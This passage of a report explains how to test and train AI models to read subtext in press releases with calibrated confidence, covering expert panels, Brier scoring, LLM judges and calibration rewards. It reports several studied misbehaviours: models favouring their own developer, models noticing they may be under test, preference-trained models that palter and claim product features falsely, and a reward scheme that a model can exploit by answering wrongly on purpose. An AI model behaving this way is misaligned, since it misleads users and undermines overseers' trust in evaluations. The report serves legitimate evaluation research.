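- Ministers have not yet decided on a rise.
- Officials are reviewing the fee.
- Ministers have decided on a rise and are waiting to announce it.

These statements range from an inference that almost any reader would accept to an accusation. Writing them out shows the difference and lets experts judge each one separately. Each statement also needs a probability and the evidence for it, because a statement can be a plausible reading of a text and still have little support.

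### Choosing the statements

A useful test set would cover several genres, including restructuring announcements, executive departures, ministry statements, central bank decisions and regulators' notices. It would also include many issuers in each genre, because ten statements from one ministry mainly test knowledge of that ministry.

As a related precaution in one of their experiments, Sage and Greco put all of a president's answers in the same part of the data, so that a model could not do well simply by learning how that president talks. Someone building a test for press releases could likewise reserve some issuers entirely for testing.

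Government statements should come from parties on different sides, with matched pairs where possible. If a left-wing and a right-wing government both said they had "no current plans" to raise a fee, and their records on fees were similar, the experts' estimates should be similar. A large gap would suggest that some experts were judging the party.

The set also needs plenty of ordinary statements with no hidden meaning, such as the library's notice about closing early. If 90 of 100 statements in a test had a hidden meaning, an assistant that always reported one would be right 90 times and get a high score for being cynical.

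A builder who picks memorable statements could easily end up with such a set. Drawing at random from everything an issuer published in a given month is safer. If the builder then adds extra examples of a rare kind, such as dismissals of chief executives, they should record how common that kind really is. Otherwise nobody can work out how an assistant would perform on the statements users usually paste in.

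### Fixing what readers could have known

Experts will find it hard to ignore what they know about later events. An expert who remembers that a company collapsed will see warnings in its press releases that few people saw at the time.

The simplest protection against hindsight is to collect readings within days of publication, before anyone knows the outcome. This also protects the test from models that have read about the outcome in their training data. But the builder then has to wait a year or more to find out what happened.

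For each statement, the builder should assemble a dated folder with the issuer's earlier statements, comparable announcements from other issuers and any filings that were public at the time. The experts and the assistant should both work from this folder. If only the experts can see last year's statement, the test measures access to documents as well as skill.

The cut-off date matters a lot for a company like Harlow. If it is listed in the US, its 8-K may not appear until a few days after the press release, so the builder could collect expert readings before and after the filing. An assistant that gave the same answer both times, when the experts had changed theirs, would have failed to use the new evidence.

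### Collecting the readings

The experts' work has four steps:

1. Each expert studies the folder alone and writes a short explanation of the statement.
2. An editor splits the explanations into single claims, merges duplicates and adds some claims that are too trusting or too cynical.
3. Each expert gives every claim a probability and cites the words, omission or document behind it, without seeing the others' answers.
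4. The experts compare evidence and may revise their probabilities. The builder keeps both sets.

The editor's additions in step 2 matter because careful experts may never write the kind of claim a careless assistant makes. Without the experts' ratings of such claims, the test would have no standard for penalising them.

The experts in step 3 need to work independently because people who see a colleague's estimate tend to move towards it. If four of them copied a fifth, the result would look like a consensus.

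With invented figures, the results for Harlow might look like this:

| Claim | Analyst | Reporter | Lawyer | Press officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow will cut consumer-division jobs within a year. | 95% | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| The board pushed Reyes out. | 60% | 75% | 40% | 35% |
| Harlow left out the number of jobs to protect its share price. | 20% | 45% | 10% | 10% |

The evidence each expert cites helps explain why their estimates differ. The lawyer might give 40 percent for Reyes because leaving out the reason could be standard legal caution. The reporter might give 75 percent because a Harlow employee has mentioned an argument in the boardroom. That may be good evidence, but it isn't in the folder and no assistant could have inferred it from the statement, so the reporter should give a second estimate without it.

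This procedure would take 500 hours of expert time if five experts spent 20 minutes on each of 300 statements. A language model could draft the list of claims for an editor to check, but the probabilities should come from people.

### Who counts as an expert

Annotators of subtext need more background than CLARITY's did. Several professions could supply it, and each brings its own likely bias.

| Expert | Useful knowledge | Likely bias |
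|---|---|---|
| Former official | How a department drafts and approves a statement | Loyalty to old colleagues, or a grudge against them |
| Financial analyst | Earlier announcements and what followed them | A financial interest in the company |
| Beat reporter, who covers one subject full time | The people involved and their history | A memory full of statements that became stories |
| Lawyer | What an issuer has to disclose, and which phrases are standard | A tendency to explain every gap as legal caution |
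| Press officer | How euphemisms and quotations get into a release | Sympathy for the issuer |

A panel of five could include one of each. Nobody should rate a statement from a current or recent employer, a client, a direct rival or a company whose shares they own. For government statements, the builder should also ask panelists about their political sympathies in advance and balance the panel accordingly, because two former officials may have served the same party.

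Background knowledge can reverse a reading. CLARITY gives the example of someone who is asked whether the Federal Reserve made the right move and replies that Bernanke is doing a great job. A reader who doesn't know that Bernanke was the Federal Reserve's chairman would think the speaker had changed the subject. A political reporter could misread a bank's results in the same way, so the builder should match experts to genres rather than use one general panel.

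An expert's readings of routine statements can reveal bias. Someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a library's closing notice has a hidden motive is probably too suspicious about Harlow as well. The builder should not remove such experts as soon as they disagree with the others, but can publish each expert's average estimate next to the results.

Balancing the experts by profession does not correct a mistake that every profession makes, such as treating "to spend time with family" as proof of a firing. The only way to correct it is to compare the experts' readings with what actually happened.

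Asking a few ordinary readers to rate the same claims would also help. If they already put the chance of job cuts at Harlow at 85 percent, an assistant adds little by pointing the cuts out. If they put it at 30 percent, they most need the explanation to cover the gap between their estimate and the experts'.

### Keeping disagreement

In the invented ratings, the average probability that the board pushed Reyes out is 52.5 percent. The average would be almost the same if all four experts had said 52 or 53 percent, but then they would agree that the statement leaves the question open. When the experts disagree, as they do in the invented ratings, an assistant could fairly present two readings with the evidence for each. The test set should therefore store every rating, not only an average or a majority vote.

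Some disagreements are about wording. One expert may take "pushed out" to mean an ultimatum, while another may also count a friendly suggestion that it was time to go. The editor can ask both to rewrite the claim until they would accept the same evidence for it. They might settle on "Reyes would have stayed if the board had wanted her to". The panel then rates the new version, and any remaining gap in the ratings is more likely to be a real difference of judgement.

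Disagreement also limits what the labels can prove. Thomas and colleagues describe CLARITY's labels as structured human judgements and warn against using a model's predictions as stand-alone evidence about a politician. That warning applies even more to a test that includes claims about motive.

### Adding outcomes

The builder should write down in advance what would settle each claim. For the job cuts, the test could be whether Harlow or a national newspaper reports within 12 months that the company has made someone in the consumer division redundant. Without such a rule, one checker might later count a transfer to another office as a job cut while another might not. Whoever checks the outcomes should not see the experts' estimates.

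Once the outcome of a claim is known, the builder should add it beside the experts' original probabilities and leave those unchanged. If the experts gave a fee rise a 30 percent chance and it happened, they were not necessarily wrong, because about three in ten claims given that probability should come true. Over several hundred claims, the outcomes will show whether the panel was generally too suspicious or too trusting.

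Many claims about motive will never be confirmed or refuted, because test builders seldom have anything like the captured documents that George used. These claims should stay in the set, marked as unresolved, with the experts' ratings as the only standard. Counting them as false would penalise every suspicion that nobody could confirm, including the correct ones.

The claims that get settled may also be unrepresentative. A hostile departure can end in a lawsuit that reveals the details, while a friendly one seldom produces any documents. A builder who looked only at departures with a known cause would overestimate how common forced exits are. The published results should therefore state how many claims of each kind remain unsettled.

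## Scoring an assistant against the experts

The experts' readings in a test set are claims with probabilities, but an assistant answers in paragraphs. To compare the two, someone first has to work out which claims the assistant made and how confident it sounded about each.

### From an answer to a list of claims

The faithful answer on Harlow includes the sentence "Harlow also gives no reason for Reyes's move and names no successor, which makes it more likely that the board pushed her out." Anyone can check the first two claims against the release. The claim that the board pushed Reyes out needs a probability, but "more likely" indicates only that the evidence raises it.

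Fact-checkers also split texts into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes three tests of a good split. The claims must be true if the source text is true, they must cover everything checkable in it, and each must make sense alone while keeping its original meaning. Tools made for fact-checking can distort a test of subtext. The prompt for splitting answers in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) tells the model to leave out hedges, which would turn "Harlow is probably cutting jobs" into "Harlow is cutting jobs" and make a careful answer look overconfident. *TriQua* (2026) reports that another tool, VeriScore, sometimes adds information that the source text does not support.

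The tester also needs to assign a percentage to each hedge. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) averages several studies of how people understand such words and gets 85 percent for "very likely", 72 for "quite likely" and 59 for "somewhat likely". Individual readings vary widely. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. If an assistant writes that a fee rise is "possible" and the experts' estimate is 30 percent, the answer is 12 points too high at the average reading and 59 points too high at the highest.

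Alternatively, the tester can ask the assistant for a percentage after it has answered. The tester needs to explain the scale, because models sometimes read it backwards in early trials for *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). A bigger problem is that the user never sees this number. An assistant could write that the board "has clearly lost patience" and then report 55 percent when asked. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) stays closer to the text by using a model to rate how decisively each assertion is worded. The most direct method is to ask a few ordinary readers what probability they took from the answer. This is slow, but a tester can do it for a sample and use the results to check a faster method.

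Even a good list of claims leaves out the answer's order, tone and evidence. "Harlow admitted" and "Harlow announced" produce the same claim, and an answer that puts the job cuts in its last sentence gets the same score as one that opens with them. People should therefore rate the wording separately and check whether the quoted phrases support the inferences.

### The Brier score against a panel

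The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In a test of subtext, the experts' judgements can take the place of the outcome. Suppose that seven of ten experts think the board pushed Reyes out. An assistant that gives this a probability of *p* misses the seven by 1 − *p* and the other three by *p*, so its average score is

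0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*²

The next table compares this with the score against a majority vote, which turns seven votes out of ten into a plain yes.

| Assistant's probability | Score against all ten experts | Score against the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Seven of the ten experts said yes, so the best answer is 0.7 when the assistant is scored against all ten. If it is scored against the majority label instead, an answer of 0.95 gets an almost perfect score, while 0.7 loses points for expressing a doubt that three experts share. Scoring against the majority label therefore rewards the overconfidence that the test is supposed to catch.

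The panel formula can also be written as (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21. The first term is the assistant's own error. The 0.21 comes from the experts' disagreement, and no answer can avoid it, so a tester should subtract it before comparing scores across statements. Otherwise the assistant will seem to do worse on statements that divide the experts.

The share of experts who vote yes can differ from the probability they would give. If seven experts put the chance at 55 percent and three put it at 45, a yes-or-no vote gives 0.7, although their average estimate is only 52 percent. When experts have given probabilities, the tester should score against those instead of ones and zeros, which makes their average the best answer. Small panels are also imprecise. With ten experts, the sampling error on a 70 percent share is about 14 points, so the tester can't tell from one claim whether 0.6 or 0.7 was the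 better answer, but can use several hundred claims to tell which assistant is closer in general.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how to choose a model to stand in for human raters. In its simulations, collecting three human ratings per item instead of one improved the choice more than the other factors tested. The paper also warns against making raters pick one option when they find several reasonable. An expert who accepts both readings of Reyes's exit might always choose the milder one, and the tally would then overstate how many experts believe it. In a test on toxic comments, choosing a model by the usual measures of agreement led to one that performed as much as 34 percent worse than the model chosen by allowing for more than one reasonable answer.

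### Measures that keep disagreement

Researchers have developed other scores for questions on which people disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which systems predicted disagreement about sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference. One task was to predict how the annotators' labels would be divided, and the other was to predict the label each annotator would choose.

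For labels with a natural order, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn the prediction into the experts' distribution. Suppose every expert thinks Harlow will cut fewer than 100 jobs. An assistant that predicts 100 to 500 is one step away, and one that predicts more than 500 is two steps away. A measure that only checks whether the labels match would give both mistakes the same score.

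The three best teams predicted individual annotators first and then combined the predictions. This may suit an expert panel, since a lawyer and a reporter are likely to differ in predictable ways. But every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show whether a system can predict new annotators. Replacing the experts with models would be premature, because earlier studies summarised in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that the spread of models' labels only partly matches human disagreement.

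*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when the data are truly uncertain, the full distribution of labels is itself the correct target. This is convincing for sarcasm, where two listeners can reasonably differ. But whether a board pushed out its chief executive is a matter of fact, and the experts disagree about it because they lack information.

### Opposite errors

Averaging an assistant's errors can hide serious mistakes. Suppose the experts give a 40 percent chance that the realignment will strengthen Harlow and a 50 percent chance that the board pushed Reyes out. An assistant says 80 and 90 percent. It is 40 points too trusting on the first claim and 40 points too suspicious on the second, so its errors average zero on a scale from trusting to suspicious.

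The tester should therefore mark each claim in advance as flattering the issuer, discrediting it or neither, and score each group separately. The type of error depends on both the claim and the direction of the gap:

| Claim | Assistant's probability too high | Assistant's probability too low |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters the issuer | Echoed framing | Injected cynicism |
| Discredits the issuer | Injected cynicism | Echoed framing |

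Adding up the squared gaps separately for each error gives two totals, each 0.16 in the Harlow example. Experts should mark the direction, because it is not always obvious. For example, job cuts may embarrass a company in front of its staff but please its investors.

### Missed subtext and false alarms

If the assistant never mentions the job cuts, there is no probability to score, and leaving the claim out of the average would reward the assistant for omitting it. The tester can count the claim as missed subtext if the experts gave it a probability of at least, say, 70 percent and agreed that a user would need to know it. A false alarm occurs when the assistant reads a hidden meaning into a statement where the experts found none, such as the library's notice about closing early.

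Scoring an assistant requires both its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. An assistant that suspects subtext in every statement would score 100 percent on both, and one that only paraphrases would score zero on both. In a hypothetical test, 60 statements have subtext and 40 do not. An assistant that finds the subtext in 48 of the 60 and reports a hidden meaning in 12 of the 40 has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent.

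The effect of these rates on users depends on how many of the statements they paste in have subtext. If only 10 of every 100 do, the same assistant will find 8 of them but also report hidden meanings in 27 statements that have none, so more than three-quarters of its reports will be wrong.

### Calibration curves

An assistant is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 percent of the claims it rates as 70 percent likely should prove true. To draw a calibration curve, a tester groups settled claims by the probability the assistant stated and plots the share of each group that proved true. For a perfectly calibrated assistant, the points lie on the diagonal.

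A calibration curve takes a lot of data. If a group has 20 claims and a true rate of 70 percent, chance alone can move the observed share by about 20 points in either direction. With 100 claims, the margin is still about 9 points. At 100 claims per group, a rough curve with five groups needs about 500 settled claims, and one with ten groups needs about 1,000. Claims about the same statement often turn out right or wrong together, so they should also come from several hundred statements.

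Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error:

error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose an assistant assigns a 70 percent probability to each of 100 claims, of which 60 come true, and 90 percent to each of another 100, of which 85 come true. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, which averages to an error of 7.5 points because the groups are the same size.

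The formula ignores the direction of each gap, and a single curve for all claims can also hide a bias. Suppose an assistant gives a 70 percent probability to a set of claims, half of them flattering and half discrediting. If 85 percent of the flattering claims and 55 percent of the discrediting ones turn out to be true, the combined figure is exactly 70 percent, even though the assistant was too suspicious, rating the flattering claims too low and the discrediting ones too high. Flattering and discrediting claims therefore need separate curves.

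A well-calibrated assistant can also be uninformative. An assistant that gives every fee a 30 percent chance of rising is calibrated if 30 percent rise, even though its forecasts don't distinguish one ministry from another. The Brier score rewards an assistant for making that distinction.

### Paired tests

Comparing an assistant's answers with the experts' can show that it is too suspicious of Harlow, but not whether it would be equally suspicious of a competitor. To find out, a tester changes only the company and compares the assistant's answers.

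| What changes | When the estimates may differ |
|---|---|
| The company named in the statement | The companies' records differ |
| The party in government | The parties' records on fees differ |
| The country | The phrase has a different conventional meaning there |
| A neutral question or a loaded one, such as "What are they hiding?" | Never, though the emphasis may |
| The assistant's own developer or another company as issuer | The companies' records differ |

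Some answers would change even if the tester sent the same prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract the share of verdicts that change when the prompt is repeated from the share that change when it is altered. If a new company name changes 18 of 100 verdicts and repetition changes 7 (invented figures), the name accounts for about 11. They call this a bias only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above 5 in 100.

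Testing how an assistant reads its own developer's statements also requires a comparison with other companies' models, because the developer may deserve a better or worse reading than its competitor. Finke and Casper made this comparison using the same stories for each model. Suppose company A's model gives a 30 percent chance that A's announcement conceals job cuts, and 50 percent when the same text carries company B's name. A third company's model gives 35 and 50 percent. Fifteen points of the first model's 20-point gap may reflect information both models have about the two companies, which leaves 5 points as a possible bias towards A.

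Betley and colleagues also swapped the user's current and prospective employers. Users considering a move to a less interesting job asked for research on whether having an interesting job matters. Claude models described the research as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. A tester could similarly swap the names in a statement where one AI company criticises another.

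Models may detect that a statement has been altered. In at least 23 of Finke and Casper's transcripts, two Claude models flagged a possible test when the news was more recent than their training data. One wrote that the user might be checking whether it would accept fabricated documents about Anthropic. Statements from invented companies avoid this problem, but they can't reveal a bias towards a real company.

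### Differences that an issuer's record justifies

An assistant can treat two institutions equally and still give different estimates for them. Suppose one ministry raised its fee within a year after 12 of 20 statements that it had "no current plans" to do so, and another did after 2 of 20. An assistant that estimates the same chance of an increase for both is ignoring the best evidence it has.

A tester can separate the effect of a ministry's record from the effect of its name by preparing four folders that pair each of two names with each of two records. The assistant's estimates should depend only on the record. If it gives the first ministry 55 percent and the second 40 percent on the same record, the 15-point difference comes from the name. With real ministries, the assistant may know relevant facts that are not in the folder, so invented names make a cleaner test.

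The choice of question also matters. Betley and colleagues note that when a user mentions investing in a company and asks about an AI bubble, a model may reasonably consider that company's prospects. They therefore ran a second test, in which a tweet only tagged a company and the user asked whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models. The tagged company's name was irrelevant to that question, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favourable to Anthropic.

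### Language models as judges

Each assistant would have to give 9,000 answers to complete five kinds of paired test on 300 statements, with two versions of each and three repetitions. Few testers can pay people to mark them all, so many use a language model as a judge, for example to match an answer's claims to the experts' list.

An AI judge's raw agreement rate can overstate how well it matches people's judgment, because some matches happen by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on comparisons between chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict 85 percent of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.51. The 85 percent leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, which may explain part of the gap. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one set of questions and twentieth on another, so a tester can't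 assume a judge that did well elsewhere will be good at marking explanations of press releases.

Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second, has declined. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026. Asking in both orders and averaging the results cancels what remains. The newer judges were still about as sensitive as the older ones to tone when the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Some of the lower marks may have been fair, because the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. In a test of subtext, a judge swayed by tone might mark down a faithful answer that sounds worried about Harlow's staff and prefer a calm one that repeats the press release.

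Leniency can hide most of the difference between two assistants. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback on students' faulty programs. Most accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. If a judge with exactly those rates marked an assistant whose answers were faithful a share *g* of the time, it would pass

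0.96*g* + 0.75(1 − *g*)

of them. An assistant with 80 percent faithful answers would pass 92 percent of the time, and one with 60 percent would pass 88 percent.

A tester can get the judge's two error rates from a sample marked by people and then solve the equation for *g*. Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction and reduced the largest error to 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with every assistant. With a judge this lenient, the correction also multiplies any error in the pass rate by nearly five.

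Small changes to a judge's instructions can have large effects:

- In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), example verdicts that were mostly acceptances made a judge 20 to 30 points more lenient than people. Examples that were mostly rejections had almost no effect.
- In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), the best model was closer to human graders than they were to each other, but a short instruction to be a "strict grader" made 14 of 17 open models unusable.
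- According to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small models graded exams as well as expensive ones when they had a marking scheme. Without one, scores rose and the judges drifted apart.

These results suggest giving the judge the experts' list of claims and a balanced set of examples, without telling it to be tough on cynicism.

Judges can also differ in severity while ranking answers about equally well. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average marks of the harshest and most generous judges differed by 219 points. Replacing a model with a newer version moved the marks by up to 133 points. Having people mark 30 to 100 essays was enough to correct most of the correctable error. A tester who changes judges mid-project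 should re-mark a fixed set of answers, or the new judge's severity could look like a change in the assistant.

Adding more model judges helps less than adding more human ones. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), errors in juries of copies of the same Qwen3 model correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so extra votes added little. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that no model or panel of models was worth more than one human judge at spotting faulty test items.

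The judge should not be told which assistant wrote an answer. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that were all written by the same model but labelled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o. Finke and Casper did not tell their judges which model wrote each answer, and found no sign that the judges favoured their own company.

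### Checking answers against published rules

*SpecEval* compares a model's answers with its developer's published rules instead of an expert's reading. A model writes test questions for each rule, and the tester keeps 20 of them. The model under test answers, and a judge decides whether each answer follows the rule. In the main comparison, the rules, the answers and the judge all come from the same developer, on the reasoning that a company's model should at least follow the company's rules when another of its models, or the same one, is the judge. Anthropic scored 82 percent, OpenAI 76 and Google 64. The three companies' rules differ, so the scores can't be used to rank them.

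A tester could use this method for rules about attributing opinions or expressing uncertainty. A judge from the assistant's own developer may miss the same problems the assistant does, though in SpecEval, averaging the verdicts of judges from three companies gave similar scores.

The judges sometimes followed a rule's wording at the expense of its purpose. One OpenAI rule on preventing imminent harm called for a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges failed answers that explained how to perform CPR, even though those instructions could save a life. A judge who applied a rule against speculation as literally might fail an answer for inferring job cuts from "roles will be affected". Each rule therefore needs examples of inferences it allows.

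### Matching the experts and being right

An assistant that matches the experts perfectly also shares their mistakes. Suppose experts give each of 100 fees a 50 percent chance of rising within a year, and 30 of them rise. An assistant that says 50 percent for every fee agrees with the experts, but one that says 30 percent matches the share of fees that rose.

| Assistant's estimate | Squared gap from the experts | Brier score against outcomes |
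|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The second assistant is more accurate, but it scores worse than the first when the tester has only the experts' ratings to compare against. Once enough claims have been settled, the tester should publish both scores and look closely at the claims on which the assistant and the experts disagreed most, because the outcomes of those claims show which of them to trust.

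An assistant can score well on a single statement by luck. If the fee goes up, an assistant that gave a 95 percent chance of an increase without evidence scores better than one that gave 30 percent. Over hundreds of statements, this luck mostly evens out.

Outcomes seldom settle claims about motive, so the tester still has to rely on the experts to judge them. Experts who have accurately predicted fee rises and job cuts deserve some trust on motives too, but less, because they have had little chance to learn from their mistakes about motives.

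## Training a model to read subtext with calibrated confidence

A developer whose assistant does badly on such a test can change its instructions or train the model further. Changing the instructions takes almost no effort, while the most demanding training methods need thousands of statements whose outcomes may not be known for a year.

### Prompting

Prompts warning against spin and unwarranted suspicion helped some models and did little for others, but they carry less risk than training. Sato and colleagues point out that further training can make a model lose skills it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

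Prompting does little to improve calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model trained only to give correct answers and prompted it to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Its calibration error on questions that combine several facts fell from 0.37 to 0.34, compared with 0.03 for a model trained with a reward for calibrated confidence.

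Letting a model reason for longer can change how it reads a statement. A listener who hears that "some students passed" usually infers that not all did. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied only the amount of reasoning, and 30 of 40 open models read "some" or "or" more literally when they reasoned more. With more reasoning, GPT-5 inferred "not all" from "some" 21 points less often. A few models, including DeepSeek-V4, became less literal.

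Inferences that depend on context often improved with longer reasoning. But if Harlow had written that "some roles" would be affected, a model might reason that this would still be true if every role were affected, and never tell the user that the wording suggests some roles would not be. Developers should test an assistant at the reasoning settings its users will have.

### Fine-tuning on reasoned readings

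In fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. These can contain only the correct interpretation or also the reasoning behind it. *Understand the Implication* (Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on indirect replies. In one example, someone who is asked "Can you make a cake?" answers "Can birds fly?", and the explanation is that a question with an obvious answer implies an equally obvious yes.

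Adding explanations raised accuracy by 11 points on average across three small models. It also helped with kinds of inference that were not in the training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote the correct explanations after seeing the right labels, so the study does not show what experts' explanations would add.

The gain may not carry over to larger models. In *PragReST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this method on Qwen3-8B. The model's accuracy rose by 2.5 points on a test of indirect answers but fell by 3.5 on a broader test of implied meaning.

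Park and colleagues had more success training models to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. A reader can make the same comparison with the ministry's alternatives. The model wrote practice problems, solved them with instructions to make this comparison, and then trained on the solutions without the instructions. After a further round of reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B gained about 5.4 and 5.5 points on average across three tests.

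The model also judged its own answers, and its judgments matched people's 80 percent of the time on 100 examples that people had checked. Self-judging is a serious weakness for subtext, because a model that already reads every euphemism as a sign of bad news could approve its own cynical readings and train on them.

Yao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on official statements. Their base model, Qwen3-14B, had an F1 score of 0.51 on Federal Reserve texts without extra training and 0.64 after fine-tuning on labels. Adding structured economic reasoning and their method for handling uncertainty raised the score to 0.73, and most of that gain came from the reasoning.

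The system's readings were also more reliable when its measured uncertainty was low (F1 score of 0.78) than when it was high (0.25). In a case study, the system failed on an implicit statement that had no clear keywords, which is the kind of statement users most need help with.

Experts' explanations can also teach a model to be confident without evidence. If the training set includes the Harlow reporter's 75 percent estimate, which depended on a private tip, the model learns to give that estimate from the press release alone. The developer should use the reporter's second estimate instead.

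### Training on the spread of expert labels

Instead of one correct label, a developer can train a model on how the experts' judgements were divided. If three of five experts think the board pushed Reyes out, the usual penalty for a model that gives this a probability of *q* is

−[0.6 ln *q* + 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)]

The penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.6. Training on the majority label would push *q* towards 1.

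*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that models trained on the spread of human labels reflected human uncertainty better than models trained on single labels or on spreads generated by algorithms. It also warns that the higher accuracy reported in earlier work may have come simply from collecting more labels, which corrected some of the majority labels.

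*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points to a missing comparison with label smoothing, which makes every label slightly less certain without using annotators' judgments. If smoothing works as well as training on the experts' disagreement, that disagreement has added nothing. The paper also describes an image dataset with about 51 annotators per picture. A vote among five experts is much less precise, so with a small panel it is better to train on the probabilities the experts gave than on their votes.

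This method teaches a model what the experts believe, including their shared mistakes. If the experts are too suspicious of governments they dislike, the model will be too.

### Preference training

Developers also train assistants on people's preferences between answers. A common formula for turning these into rewards, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B at

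*e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

where *r* is an answer's reward. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the cynical answer on Harlow to the faithful one because it is wittier and sounds better informed (an invented figure). The cynical answer then gets a reward 0.41 higher, since ln(60/40) = 0.41, and training makes such answers more likely. Whether the board really fired Reyes has no effect on the calculation, because the raters don't know.

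Raters may also favour answers that agree with them. A rater who distrusts the ministry will probably like reading that it has already decided, and one who supports it may prefer to read that there is nothing to worry about. Preference training can therefore encourage a model both to be cynical and to repeat the user's framing.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when training rewards immediate user satisfaction. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech made without caring whether it is true, and the paper takes the term from him. In the main experiment, a shopping assistant answered questions about products. Sometimes it had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, and sometimes it had no information about the feature.

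| What Llama-3-8B knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80 percent of answers getting the top rating. The models' internal estimates of what was true had worsened much less than their claims, so the training had mainly weakened the link between the two.

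Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, rose by 58 percent in the shopping test. It also became more harmful, as the associated loss to customers nearly doubled. An assistant palters if it tells a worried employee only that Harlow is focusing on growth and keeping Reyes as an adviser. It can also palter cynically, by mentioning the lack of a named successor but not the advisory role.

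The effect was weaker in other tests, with paltering rising by about 8 percent on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios and by about 4 percent on political questions. The trained models were small and are now old, and people often disagreed about which answers were misleading. The shopping result is still a strong warning because the raters, like most people reading an explanation of a press release, could not see the facts they needed to spot a bad answer.

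When Liang and colleagues also told assistants to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests, misleading language generally increased. A company that puts an assistant on its website to explain its announcements creates the same conflict.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), scores each answer on whether it is right and how well its stated confidence fits. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence, then

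reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The second term is the Brier score. The next table compares this with a reward for correctness alone.

| Claim | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| True, stated at 70% | 1 | 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 |
| False, stated at 70% | 0 | 0 − 0.7² = −0.49 |
| True, stated at 99% | 1 | 0.9999 |
| False, stated at 99% | 0 | −0.98 |

The correctness reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded certainty, and it penalizes a confident mistake no more than a hesitant one. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0, so the model learns to guess.

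To check the RLCR formula, suppose a claim has a probability *p* of being true. The average reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence *q* equals the true probability *p*. For a claim that is true 70 percent of the time, stating 70 percent confidence gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 95 percent gives 0.43. A model that states the true probability gets *p*² on average, so the reward also favors answers that are more likely to be correct.

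Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose when the Brier term has more weight than correctness. If it has twice the weight, an answer with a 40 percent chance of being right, given honestly at 40 percent confidence, scores 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or −0.08, on average. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence scores 0. In experiments on practical datasets, they found this kind of cheating only with rewards that allowed it.

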